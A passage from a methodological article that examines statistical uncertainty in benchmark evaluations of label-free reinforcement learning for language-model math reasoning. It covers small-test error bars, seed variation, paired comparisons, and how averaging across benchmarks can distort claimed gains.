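
| Test | Problems | 1 answer each | 16 answers each | Unlimited answers | 16 answers each, claim limited to these problems |
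|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME, one year | 30 | 8.4 | 6.5 | 6.3 | 1.4 |
| AMC | 83 | 5.0 | 3.9 | 3.8 | 0.8 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 |

The last column applies when measuring only how well the model does on these particular problems, as with TTRL's scores on the questions it trained on. The problems' difficulty is then fixed, so the between-problem variance drops out, and sampling more answers can make the error arbitrarily small. A claim that a method improves mathematical reasoning needs the larger error, which includes that variance, so JURY-RL's ±1.8 points for AIME 2024 is too narrow for such a claim.

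AIME questions are not a random sample from a pool, so the formula is only approximate. Scores will vary less from year to year than it implies if the exam's writers balance easy and hard questions, and more if some years are harder overall. The results from four years of the exam below show that the formula still gives the right order of magnitude.

Two common shortcuts make a score look more certain than it is. One is to treat 16 answers to each of 30 problems as 480 independent results, which gives a standard error of 2.1 points instead of 6.5. Miller warns against this because answers to the same problem are not independent. The other is to lower the temperature or decode greedily, so that repeated tests give the same score. Each pᵢ then becomes 0 or 1, and the randomness within problems turns into variance between them, which repeating the test cannot reduce. In Miller's example of a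 true-or-false test, with success probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, this triples the between-problem variance from 1/12 to 1/4. Greedy decoding can also shift the average. If the probabilities are spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, the model scores 67% when it samples and 75% when it decodes greedily.

### Repeating the test with new seeds

An evaluation seed is the number that fixes the random choices in one run of a test. A new seed produces new answers to the same problems, so the spread of scores across seeds measures only the randomness in answering those problems.

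In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine open reasoning models, with about 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, 20 times each on AIME 2024, the 40-problem AMC and MATH-500. Scores for the same model differed between random seeds by up to 15 points on AIME and 13 on AMC. Researchers who ran the test once before training and once after could therefore report a sizeable gain or loss for a model whose ability had not changed.

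The paper's text gives the standard deviation as 5 to 15 points, but the upper figure must be a range (the gap between the best and worst runs). If the answers are independent, the standard deviation of a 30-problem score cannot exceed 9.1 points, its value when the model has an even chance of solving each problem. Twenty draws from a normal distribution span about 3.7 standard deviations on average, so a standard deviation of 4 points is enough to produce a range of 15. In the paper's table of ten-seed results on AIME 2024, most standard deviations are between 3 and 6 points.

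Those results also provide a check on the AIME example. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, a small model that DeepSeek trained on the outputs of its larger R1, averaged 28.7% with a standard deviation of 4.8 points. These figures imply a within-problem variance of about 0.07 and a between-problem variance of about 0.14. The assumed values of 0.09 and 0.12 are close to these and, if anything, understate how much the score depends on the choice of problems.

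Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten seeds for small tests. If single runs have a standard deviation of 5 points, the average of ten runs has a standard error of 1.6 points. Using more seeds measures a model's performance on AIME 2024 more precisely, but it doesn't make AIME 2024 more representative of other exams.

They also ran the same models on five computing clusters with different hardware, and AIME scores varied by up to 8 points for one model and 6 for another. Some of this variation may also be sampling error, because with ten seeds per cluster, chance alone would put about 4 points between the highest and lowest of the five averages. The rest suggests that scores before and after training should come from the same machines and software.

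### Comparing two models problem by problem

A gain is a difference between two scores, and both contain error. When only the two scores and their standard errors are available, the standard error of the difference is √(SE₁² + SE₂²). For two AIME scores with a standard error of 6.5 points each, it is 9.2 points.

When both models have answered the same problems, a paired comparison is more precise. For each problem, the difference dᵢ is the score after training minus the score before it. The gain is the mean of these differences, and its standard error is √(Var(dᵢ)/n). Whatever makes a problem hard for both models cancels out. In the AIME example with 16 answers per problem, a correlation of 0.5 between the two models' success probabilities reduces the standard error from 9.2 to 6.6 points, and a correlation of 0.8 reduces it to 4.4. A high correlation is plausible between a model and its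 trained version. Extra answers per problem also become more useful, because pairing removes much of the between-problem variance. At a correlation of 0.8, going from one answer to 16 halves the standard error, from 8.7 points to 4.4.

When each model gives one answer per problem, McNemar's test can be used to compare them. It ignores the problems that both models solve or both fail, and calculates the probability that a fair coin would divide the remaining ones at least as unevenly. If a trained model solves five AIME problems that the original failed, and fails none that the original solved, the two-sided probability is 6%. With six gained and none lost, it is 3%. The smallest gain that passes the usual 5% threshold on one AIME is therefore 20 points. If the trained model loses one problem, it must gain eight to pass.

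Miller turns the question round and calculates how many problems a test needs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference δ, with a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none,

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · Var(dᵢ) / δ²

With Var(dᵢ) = 1/9 and δ = 3 points, n is about 969. (Miller uses 1/9 for two models whose success probabilities are evenly spread and have a correlation of 0.5, but the variance in that case is 1/12, which lowers n to about 730.) For a 30-problem test, the same calculation gives a smallest reliably detectable difference of 15 to 17 points. Many of the AIME gains in the label-free papers are smaller than this, including all but one in RENT's table.

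The bootstrap gives an interval for a gain without a formula. A program draws 30 problems at random from the 30 in the test, with replacement, so some appear twice or more and others not at all. It recalculates the gain for this set, keeping each problem's scores from before and after training paired. After 10,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the recalculated gains form the interval. The interval applies beyond the test's own problems only if the program resamples problems. Hochlehnert and colleagues use the word "bootstrapping" for averaging over several evaluation runs, which leaves the set of problems unchanged.

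### Why the usual intervals are too narrow

The rule of two standard errors relies on the central limit theorem, under which the mean of many independent results is approximately normally distributed. Thirty results may not be enough, especially when a model solves very few of the problems. The normal approximation then gives absurd intervals. The table compares these intervals with Wilson intervals, which are designed for proportions, for a model that answers each of 30 problems once.

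| Problems solved | Score | Normal 95% interval | Wilson 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% to 0% | 0% to 11.4% |
| 1 | 3.3% | −3.1% to 9.8% | 0.6% to 16.7% |
| 9 | 30.0% | 13.6% to 46.4% | 16.7% to 47.9% |

A model that fails all 30 problems may still be able to solve one in ten similar problems, but the normal interval around its score has zero width. The bootstrap interval also has zero width, because resampling 30 failures can only produce failures.

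In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested how reliable confidence intervals are on small tests. They drew 100 true accuracies evenly between 0 and 1, simulated 200 sets of test results for each, with 3, 10, 30 or 100 problems, and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true accuracy. With 100 problems, the 95% normal intervals contained it 92.5% of the time. Normal intervals did worse on smaller tests, and bootstrap intervals also fell short of their stated level. Wilson intervals came close to their stated level at every test size.

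So did Bayesian intervals, which start from the assumption that every accuracy is equally likely and update it with the results. S correct answers to N problems give a Beta(1 + S, 1 + N − S) distribution. For zero correct out of 30, the 95% interval runs from 0.1% to 11.2%. In simulated paired comparisons on small tests, Bowyer and colleagues found that only the Bayesian methods gave intervals that contained the true value as often as stated.

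Miller recommends standard errors from the central limit theorem and considers the bootstrap unnecessary in ordinary cases. This conflicts with Bowyer and colleagues' advice for small tests. They have the better case there, and they agree that the normal approximation works with thousands of problems. But using the normal approximation on a small test is a smaller mistake than using the wrong standard error. In the AIME example with 16 answers per problem, leaving out the between-problem variance shrinks the standard error from 6.5 points to 1.4.

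### Repeating the training

A training seed fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the order of the problems and the solutions sampled for each. Runs of the same method with different training seeds produce different models. Testing one of these models with a hundred evaluation seeds would show precisely how good it is, but wouldn't show how well a model from another training run would do.

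In *CircuitLens* (2026), Chen, Jiao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with gold labels on subsets of about 1,700 problems, using five training seeds per subset. In one method, they selected the problems that least activated certain internal components of the model, and they compared this with a random choice. Models trained on the selected problems averaged 85.8% on GSM8K, against 83.8% for those trained on random ones.

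McNemar's test on individual GSM8K problems gave p = 0.00033 for this advantage, which is strong evidence that these trained models would also differ on similar problems. Someone choosing a training method needs to know whether the advantage would appear again in a new run, and the evidence for that is much weaker. The five runs on the selected problems had a standard deviation of 2.5 points, and when Chen and colleagues fitted a statistical model that allowed the advantage to vary between training runs, the probability that it was positive was 91.3%.

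Larger tests don't reduce this variation between runs. On GSM8K, which has 1,319 problems, the standard deviation was 2.5 points, about twice the standard error of one greedy score. On MATH-500, the same condition had a standard deviation of 3.9 points. Some other conditions varied far less, such as random problems at 0.6 points on GSM8K, so researchers can't safely apply an estimate from one method to another.

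### Does Intuitor match gold-label training?

The abstract of the Intuitor paper claims that the method matches gold-label training on mathematical benchmarks. For Qwen2.5-3B, the model that Zhao and colleagues feature most prominently, Intuitor trails by 3.4 points on GSM8K (79.2% against 82.6%) and by 2.4 points on MATH-500 (61.2% against 63.6%). With one greedy answer per problem, the standard error of the difference without pairing is

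√[(0.826 × 0.174 + 0.792 × 0.208)/1319] = 1.5 points on GSM8K

√[(0.636 × 0.364 + 0.612 × 0.388)/500] = 3.1 points on MATH-500

The 95% interval for the gold-label lead on GSM8K is 0.4 to 6.4 points which, taken at face value, is evidence that the methods do not perform equally. On MATH-500 the interval is −3.6 to 8.4 points, so Intuitor could be slightly ahead, or it could be behind by more than the 6.8 points it gained over the untrained model. MATH-500 is too small to distinguish these possibilities, so failing to detect a difference on it does not show that the methods are equal.

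To support a claim of parity, researchers have to state in advance the largest difference that would still count as a match, then show that the whole interval lies within that margin. With a margin of 2 points and scores like these, an unpaired comparison would need about 4,500 problems, even if the observed difference were zero. Zhao and colleagues could have reduced that number by using a paired comparison, since both trained models answered the same problems.

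The GSM8K deficit is less certain than its interval suggests. Among the other Qwen models in the paper, the 1.5B version also trails gold-label training, by 3.6 points, or about two standard errors, but the 7B version leads by 4.4 points, or more than three. The method may work better on larger models, but variation between training runs could also shift results in both directions. If each run added an independent error with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, which is within the range Chen and colleagues observed on GSM8K, the standard error of the 3.4-point deficit would rise from 1.5 to 2.6 points, and the deficit would no longer be distinguishable from chance. On this evidence, Intuitor comes close to gold-label training for the 3B model, but neither equality nor a deficit is established.

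### Large gains and close rankings

Chance cannot explain the best-known TTRL result, the 27.3-point gain of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AIME 2024. For a claim about these 30 questions alone, the standard error of the gain is at most 2.7 points, a tenth of the gain. For a claim about AIME problems in general, the standard error is at most 10.8 points, and the gain is still 2.5 times that. This second limit ignores the fact that both scores come from the same questions and assumes that all the variance is between problems.

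One lucky training run is not a plausible explanation either, because all ten models in the main TTRL results improved on both AMC and MATH-500, in separate training runs. The AIME gain may overstate the true improvement, since it is the largest of ten and the largest result in a group tends to include some good luck. Still, something in the training raised the score, though statistics cannot show whether it was better reasoning, practice on the questions or a better answer format.

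Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct made a smaller gain in the same table, rising from 4.6% to 10.0% on AIME. Whether that gain could be chance depends on which questions the claim covers. For the 30 questions the model had practised, the standard error is at most 1.7 points, so the improvement is real. For AIME problems in general, the standard error without pairing could be as high as 6.7 points, which is larger than the 5.4-point gain.

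Rankings between methods are much less reliable, because competing methods often score within a few points of one another. Suppose six methods produce equally good models, and each model answers 30 AIME problems 16 times. With the within-problem variance of 0.09, sampling error alone would spread the six scores over about 3.5 points, and the top-scoring method would lead the second by nearly one point on average.

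*TGRL*, by Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), compares six gold-label training methods in this way, on models with 14 and 32 billion parameters. For the smaller model, the scores on AIME 2024 run from 55.2% to 63.4%, a wider spread than sampling error would produce, so some of these models probably differ on that exam. The order at the top is less certain, because the standard error for a difference between two such scores is about 1.9 points, even if the claim is only about the 30 problems on the exam. The new method leads the runner-up by 2.2 points on AIME 2024 and 1.5 points on AIME 2025. For the larger model, its lead on AIME 2025 is 0.4 points, or about two correct answers out of 480.

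Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the tests are small, and they repeated the AIME and AMC evaluations with five seeds. However, they repeated them only for their own method and for GRPO, which trailed by 5.9 points on AIME 2024, and not for the closer competitors. Repeated evaluation also can't show whether the methods would rank the same after a second training run.

TTRL-Guard's 8.5-point lead over plain TTRL on AIME 2025 has a similar weakness. With four answers per question, the lead's standard error could be as high as 5.1 points for those questions alone. At that upper limit, the lead is less than two standard errors, even without allowing for variation between training runs.

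### Better practice in 2026

Some recent studies of gold-label training address parts of this problem, and their methods would work just as well for label-free training. In *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration*, Kim and No (2026) tested REFT, a method that makes the openings of solutions sampled in training more varied. The AIME scores in their main table are all multiples of 3.33 points, as expected with a single answer per problem. They also repeated the core comparisons with three training seeds. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the average AIME 2024 score was 21.1% with REFT and 14.4% with plain GRPO, each with a standard deviation of 1.9 points.

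Three runs are enough to show that a result depends on one lucky seed, but too few to measure the variation well. On a 30-problem test, a standard deviation of 1.92 points across three runs means that two runs solved the same number of problems and the third solved one more or one fewer. Hochlehnert and colleagues varied only the evaluation seed and got a standard deviation of 3.2 points for the untrained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same exam. Unless Kim and No used greedy decoding, their three runs probably agree more closely than a larger number of runs would. Kim and No note that the ranges for their 3B models partly overlap on AIME.

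In their study of what gold-label training changes in Qwen3-4B-Base, Zhang and colleagues reduced the error that comes from the choice of problems by pooling the AIME exams of 2022 to 2025 into a test of 120 problems. They sampled 16 answers to each. Using four times as many problems as a single exam halves the standard error, from 6.5 to 3.2 points in the earlier example. Their results for the separate years show that a single exam can be misleading.

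| Exam | Before training | After training | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2022 | 7.1% | 15.2% | 8.1 |
| AIME 2023 | 10.6% | 16.0% | 5.4 |
| AIME 2024 | 12.5% | 23.1% | 10.6 |
| AIME 2025 | 9.8% | 22.9% | 13.1 |
| All four | 10.0% | 19.3% | 9.3 |

The same training raised the same model's score by 5.4 points on one exam and 13.1 on another. Across the four years, the scores after training have a standard deviation of 4.3 points. Sampling error with 16 answers per problem would produce a standard deviation of less than 2. The rest of the variation comes from differences between the exams, including any difference in how familiar the model was with their problems.

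Zhang and colleagues also calculate intervals by resampling problems 10,000 times within each group of exams, using the same resampled problems for both sides of a comparison. In one experiment, two ways of taking words from the trained model while the base model wrote its solutions differed by 5.2 points, with a 95% interval from 3.1 to 7.6. The interval can be this narrow because both systems answered the same 120 problems. They describe an advantage as uncertain when its interval includes zero, as with a lead of 5.9 points in pass@256. The base model's score ranged from about 8.2% to 10.3% across repeated evaluations, so they did not interpret a drop of 1.5 points in another experiment as an effect. They also chose which version of the trained model to test by its score on separate problems.

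Their main comparison still uses a single trained model, so the intervals do not cover variation between training runs. A study could combine the strengths of both designs by testing three training runs on 120 problems, with 16 answers per problem. The standard error of the average gain would be about 2.5 points, and the study would have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 7 points. These figures assume the variances of the earlier AIME example, a correlation of 0.8 between the models before and after training, and a standard deviation of 2 points between runs.

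## Averaging gains over several benchmarks

Papers on label-free training usually rank methods by their average score across several tests. An average over five tests draws on many more problems than a score on one, but it is less reliable than that number suggests because the papers discussed here give every test the same weight, whatever its size. Each problem in the smallest test therefore counts the most, and that test also contributes most of the chance error.

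### What one problem is worth

If an average covers m tests and one of them has n problems, solving one more of those problems on every attempt raises the average by 100/(m·n) points. AIME has 30 problems and GSM8K has 1,319, so one AIME problem counts about 44 times as much as one GSM8K problem.

The standard error of the average follows from the standard errors of the single tests, provided that the tests consist of different problems:

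SE(average) = √(SE₁² + SE₂² + … + SEₘ²) / m

*Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) adds up the variances in this way to put error bars on an equal-weight average that includes AIME and GSM8K. The label-free papers give no such error bars for their averages.

The table applies the formula to the five tests in the RENT paper. It assumes 16 answers per problem and uses the variances from the earlier AIME example for every test (0.12 between problems and 0.09 within them).

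| Test | Problems | Effect of one problem on the average, in points | Share of all problems | Share of the average's variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 30 | 0.67 | 1% | 66% |
| AMC | 83 | 0.24 | 3% | 24% |
| GPQA | 448 | 0.04 | 19% | 4% |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 0.04 | 21% | 4% |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 0.02 | 55% | 2% |

The average over the five tests has a standard error of 1.6 points. Two thirds of its variance comes from AIME, which contributes only 1% of the problems. Without AIME, the standard error would be 1.2 points, so including it makes the average less certain even though it adds problems.

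### RENT's lead over TTRL

Prabhudesai and colleagues compared their low-entropy reward with other label-free rewards on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They reimplemented TTRL's majority-vote reward and ran the published code for Intuitor.

| Test | RENT | TTRL | Intuitor | RENT minus TTRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 91.1 | 93.3 | 92.9 | −2.2 |
| MATH-500 | 82.3 | 82.2 | 78.3 | +0.1 |
| AMC | 51.8 | 52.1 | 52.5 | −0.3 |
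| AIME 2024 | 27.0 | 17.2 | 20.0 | +9.8 |
| GPQA | 36.5 | 34.6 | 33.7 | +1.9 |
| Average of all five | 57.74 | 55.88 | 55.48 | +1.86 |
| Average without AIME | 65.43 | 65.55 | 64.35 | −0.12 |

They conclude that RENT is the best method on average, but add that it performs about as well as TTRL and Intuitor except on AIME. The second statement describes the results better. RENT's lead on AIME is 9.8 points, or about three problems, and when AIME is left out of the average, TTRL is level with RENT or marginally ahead.

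The three-problem difference on AIME is not just sampling noise, since with 64 answers per question its standard error is only about 1 point for those 30 questions, on which both models had practised. For AIME problems in general, the standard error is 4 to 6 points if the two models' success probabilities have a correlation between 0.5 and 0.8. The lead in the five-test average then has a standard error of 1.0 to 1.6 points, so the lead is less than two standard errors, even before allowing for variation between training runs.

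RENT's deficit on GSM8K is at least as well established as its lead on AIME. The deficit is only 2.2 points, but it was measured on 1,319 problems and is between two and three standard errors. GSM8K is also the only one of the five tests for which the models trained on problems separate from the test problems. Yet the deficit lowers RENT's five-test average by 0.4 points, while the AIME lead raises it by 2.0.

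### Three figures for one TTRL result

The original TTRL paper summarises its results as relative gains, which adds a second kind of weighting. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Zuo and colleagues report an average gain of 76% across AIME 2024, AMC, MATH-500 and GPQA. They averaged the four scores before training (31.1%) and after it (54.9%), then divided the difference by the first average. Calculating the relative gain on each test and averaging the four results would give 94%. The mean absolute gain is 23.8 points.

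| Tests in the average | Mean gain in points | Relative gain of the mean score | Mean of the relative gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 23.8 | 76% | 94% |
| Without AIME | 22.6 | 61% | 55% |
| Without GPQA | 32.2 | 101% | 127% |

All nine figures are correct. The two percentages differ because the mean of the relative gains weights every test equally, while the relative gain of the mean score weights each test's relative gain by its starting score. AIME started at 12.9%, so it gets about 10% of the weight in the relative gain of the mean score, compared with 25% in the mean of the relative gains. This difference matters because AIME's relative gain is 212%. Dropping AIME lowers the mean gain in score by only 1.2 points, but it lowers the mean of the relative gains by 39 percentage points.

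A relative gain is divided by the starting score, so a low starting score inflates it. If Qwen2.5-Math-7B had solved one fewer AIME problem before training and the same number afterwards, its relative gain on AIME would rise from 212% to about 320%, and the mean of the four relative gains would rise from 94% to 121%. The mean gain in points would rise from 23.8 to 24.6. Intuitor's smallest model started at 0.2% on GSM8K because it mishandled the prompts, so its relative gain is about 35,000%. With a starting score of zero, the relative gain would be undefined.

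Percentage points also have a weakness, because a gain from 90% to 95% counts the same as one from 40% to 45%, even though it halves the number of errors. But readers can calculate any of these measures if they know both scores, whereas they can't recover the scores from a percentage gain alone.

### SARL against gold-label training

Some papers use an average to claim that a label-free method beats training with correct answers. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SARL*, reward the shape of the model's reasoning. A program splits each solution into steps, groups similar steps with the help of a separate language model, and links two groups whenever a step from one follows a step from the other. The reward is

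reward = C/2 + 1/(1 + L)

where C measures how often two neighbours of a group are themselves linked, and L is the average number of links on the shortest path between two groups. Three groups in a chain have C = 0 and L = 4/3, which gives a reward of 0.43. If all three are linked to one another, the reward is 1. Correct answers play no part in it.

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on 933 past AIME problems from 1983 to 2024 and tested it on AIME 2025, AMC 2023, MATH-500 and Minerva, with eight answers per problem. Training with the GRPO algorithm raised the average score by 11.9% using the structure reward and by 11.1% using gold labels. The abstract gives 11.6%, but the paper's tables list that figure for a version that rewards only C. The last column below converts the differences back into numbers of correct answers. The AMC scores fit the 40-problem version of that test.

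| Test | Before training | Gold labels | SARL | SARL minus gold labels | Difference in correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 31.67 | 46.67 | 45.83 | −0.8 | −2 of 240 |
| AMC 2023 | 82.81 | 84.38 | 87.50 | +3.1 | +10 of 320 |
| MATH-500 | 90.10 | 93.15 | 93.30 | +0.2 | +6 of 4,000 |
| Minerva | 53.45 | 62.45 | 61.99 | −0.5 | −10 of 2,176 |
| Average | 64.51 | 71.66 | 72.16 | +0.5 | |

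The SARL model's lead of 0.8 percentage points in relative gain over the gold-label model is half a point in the average score. One AIME problem changes the four-test average by 0.83 points, and one problem in this AMC set changes it by 0.63, so the lead is smaller than the effect of a single problem on either test. The lead comes from AMC, and without that test the gold-label model is ahead by 67.4% to 67.0%. Over all 6,736 attempts, the SARL model gave four more correct answers than the gold-label model.

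Sampling error alone gives the difference a standard error of about 0.9 points if the within-problem variance is 0.09, as assumed earlier. Wang and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that they trained each model once and claim no statistical significance for small differences. They nevertheless state in the abstract that SARL outperforms training with ground-truth answers. On the other two models, training with ground-truth answers scored higher than SARL, by 1.0 points on Qwen3-8B and 2.7 points on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.

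The results do support the conclusion that all four methods improve the average score. Gold labels, SARL and two other label-free rewards each raised it by 6.6 to 7.7 points, or roughly three to four standard errors. The four methods lie within about one point of each other, so their order could easily change in a second experiment.

The same paper shows why percentage gains from different models are not comparable. Gold-label training raised the average score by 24.8% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and by 12.9% for Qwen3-8B. Llama gained fewer points than Qwen (4.6 versus 8.2), but its percentage gain was larger because it started at 18.7% and Qwen at 63.1%.

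### Which tests go into an average

Several tests count as separate pieces of evidence only if they measure different things. AMC and AIME are rounds of the same contest, and many problems in MATH, the source of MATH-500, come from earlier AMC and AIME exams. A method that helps a model with short-answer contest problems will probably raise all three scores, so these gains are closer to one finding than to three. The seven-test average in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards from a Contrastive Perspective* includes the AIME exams of 2024, 2025 and 2026 as separate tests. AIME therefore has three sevenths of the weight, and a fourth test, HMMT 2025, is another high-school contest.

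Lin and Lin (2026), in *Balance of Benchmarks*, measured how much repetition can distort a ranking. They collected published scores for 354 model configurations, repeated some of the benchmarks several times with identical scores, and recalculated the ranking. With equal weights, the models moved by 1.95 places on average. Lin and Lin propose dividing each benchmark's weight by a measure of how many benchmarks on the list have similar descriptions, so that two identical entries share the weight of one. This reduced the average movement to 0.63 places, but it did not make the rankings better at predicting results on benchmarks left out of the calculation. Three years of AIME can be handled more simply, by treating them as one test with 90 problems.

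A test on which models already score near the maximum causes a different distortion, pulling every average gain towards zero. It also barely separates the methods. In the SARL comparison, all four trained models started at 90.1% on MATH-500 and ended between 93.1% and 93.3%. Including such a test has little effect on statistical significance, since a test on which no model can improve reduces the average lead and its standard error in about the same proportion. But it makes averages from different papers hard to compare, because a paper with more easy tests will report smaller gains for the same method. Easy tests are still worth keeping because, as Lin and Lin point out, a test that is too easy for strong models can still distinguish weak ones. Mistral-7B-Instruct, for example, started at 0.2% on AIME and 38.1% on GSM8K in the RENT experiments, so only GSM8K was of much use for evaluating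 it.

The real ceiling can be lower than 100%, because some reference answers are wrong and some questions have no clear answer. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, gave 300 GSM8K questions to several leading models and inspected every question that at least one model got wrong. They found 26 badly written questions and one wrong reference answer, or 9% of the sample, although their introduction mentions 5%. *KisMATH* (2025) reports a much lower rate, with 11 wrong reference answers and 9 ambiguous questions among 1,000 GSM8K test problems, identified by comparing the reference answers with those of OpenAI's o3 model.

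The gap probably reflects how strictly each team judged the wording. A model may still answer a badly written question correctly if it reads the question as the writer intended. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct reached 96.7% on GSM8K after RENT training, which would hardly be possible if 9% of the questions were impossible to get right. Still, a model at that level has little room left to improve its score.

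Cleaning up the tests is slow. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) identifies invalid GSM8K questions that Vendrow and colleagues had missed. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, looked for questions on which stronger models agree with the reference answer less often than weaker ones do, and found that errors in GSM8K had passed unchanged into benchmarks built from it. New tests have errors too. According to *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), a review of FrontierMath, a set of 350 difficult problems from the research group Epoch AI, led to 135 corrections and 12 removals, which together affected 42% of the problems.

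Grading programs can also make errors. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026) describes a MATH-500 grader that rejects a correct fraction because the model used a different LaTeX command for it, and two graders that reject the answer "C" because the reference has the letter in brackets. Such errors lower the maximum score a model can reach. They can also inflate gains, because training that happens to steer a model towards the accepted notation will raise its score on several tests at once, and averaging those tests will not remove the error.

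Researchers choose which tests to report. The five tests in the RENT comparison allow 26 different averages of two or more tests. RENT leads TTRL in 18 of them, including every one that contains AIME, and TTRL leads in the other 8. In the TTRL paper, leaving out GPQA would have raised the headline figure from 76% to 101%. Zuo and colleagues deserve credit for including it, because their best-known model got worse on that test. A reader who sees only one average can't know how many others the researchers could have reported. Researchers have less room to choose among averages if they pick the tests before training or keep to the set that earlier papers used.

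### Remedies and their limits

The simplest remedy is to publish every test score with its own interval. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) recommends using Bayesian intervals and declaring a difference only when two intervals do not overlap. This rule is easy to apply but too strict. For two scores with equal standard errors, it requires a gap of 3.9 standard errors, whereas an ordinary unpaired test requires 2.8 and a paired test usually fewer. An interval for the difference between the scores uses the data better.

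Leaving out one test at a time, as in the recalculations above, takes a minute and needs only the published table. It shows whether a conclusion depends on a single test, but not how large the chance error is. A ranking that stays the same whichever test is left out could still be due to luck in training.

Pooling weights every problem equally, rather than every test. For the five tests of the RENT comparison, TTRL then leads by 77.5% to 76.8%. This average has a smaller standard error, but more than half of the pooled problems come from GSM8K, the easiest test. Neither weighting is correct in itself, because someone interested in grade-school arithmetic should weight the results differently from someone interested in competition problems. Leading under only one of the two weightings doesn't show that a method has a general advantage.

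The bootstrap can give a confidence interval for any of these averages. The procedure in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) resamples the problems, keeping all attempts on a problem together, and recalculates the whole average each time. The report notes that the resulting interval leaves out variation between training runs and systematic grading errors. The report also averages related tests within each category before averaging the categories. This prevents a large group of similar tests from dominating the average, but someone has to choose the categories.

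A hierarchical model is meant to reduce the noise from small tests by assuming that a model's accuracies on different tests are related. It moves an extreme score on a small test closer to what the other results would predict. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) gives an example of two models that have the same number of correct answers on two large tasks (5,000 and 10,000) but differ on a small one (100 and 115). The bootstrap interval for the difference in average accuracy runs from −5.9 to +1.0 points, which includes zero, and the paper counts this as a wrong conclusion. The hierarchical model reduces the small task's influence by using prior information about performance on the tasks. Its extra precision therefore comes from an assumption that can hardly be checked with only four or five tests. AIME is also so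 much harder than GSM8K that results on one may be a poor guide to results on the other.

Tables with many methods and many tests need a correction for the number of comparisons. Prabhudesai and colleagues' full comparison has four training rewards and five tests, which gives 6 pairs of methods on each test and 30 comparisons in total. If the methods were equally good, one or two of the 30 would look significant at the usual 5% threshold on average. The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of comparisons. With one answer per AIME problem, a method that solved every problem its rival solved would then have to solve 11 more to pass the threshold, compared with 6 for a single comparison.

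*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) recommends combining such corrections with a paired analysis, which recovers some of the lost precision. Mandujano Reyes tested the approach on six models that had answered the same 1,497 multiple-choice questions. A test with only 30 problems gives imprecise estimates even with pairing.

Another approach is to replace the mean with the interquartile mean, which discards the lowest and highest quarter of all results and averages the rest. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) recommend it in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, a study of programs that learn to play video games. Scores in that field are usually ratios to human performance, and one game with an enormous ratio can dominate the mean, much as a low AIME starting score dominates a mean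 of relative gains. In their data, they needed far fewer training runs to detect the same improvement with the interquartile mean than with the median. They also found that the ranking of methods could change depending on which summary statistic they used.

The interquartile mean suits dozens of games with several training runs each, but is much less useful for one row of five scores. Trimming the highest and lowest scores from the RENT and TTRL rows removes GSM8K, the easiest test, and AIME, the hardest. RENT then averages 56.9% to TTRL's 56.3%, but only because of GPQA, a science test. TTRL is slightly ahead on the other two remaining tests combined.

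Trimming can also hide failures. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a well-known algorithm that occasionally failed catastrophically in almost every environment, and warns that discarding those runs would conceal a real defect. In *SUN* (2026), one method ranks second by the interquartile mean and fifth by the median, because it collapses in some runs on the two hardest tasks. Label-free training sometimes collapses too, as Intuitor did at a higher learning rate, so a summary over training runs should count the collapses instead of trimming them.

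### Why several tests are still better than one

Despite these problems, an average is still better evidence than a single test. If a method gains 3 points on each of four tests and each gain has a standard error of 3 points, each result alone is weak evidence of improvement. The average gain is also 3 points, but its standard error is only 1.5. Averaging also helps prevent researchers from picking the test with the largest gain after seeing the results.

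Agreement between the tests provides evidence that the average does not show. In the main TTRL results, 23 of 24 scores rose across six models and four tests, and in the RENT results all 30 did. Chance would not produce such a consistent pattern, even though many of the individual gains are too small to be convincing alone. The new method in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards from a Contrastive Perspective*, which trains with gold labels, averages 44.4% against 42.8% for the runner-up and leads it on all seven tests. Without the test where its lead is largest, it would still be 1.1 points ahead. This is stronger evidence than RENT's slightly larger lead over TTRL, which disappears when one test is removed.

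How far the agreement can be trusted depends on how the researchers trained the models. Zuo and colleagues trained a separate copy of the model for each test, as did Prabhudesai and colleagues, so one lucky training run could have raised only one of their scores. Wang and colleagues tested a single trained model per method on all four tests, so a lucky run would raise all four scores together, and averaging them would not reduce that error.

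## Re-testing the starting models: base, instruct and the choice of baseline

An unusually low starting score inflates the measured gain. This matters for label-free training because teams have reported very different starting scores for the same models. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the base model behind TTRL's best-known results, scores from 0% to 72% on MATH-500 before any further training, depending on how researchers test it.

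### What changes a score without training

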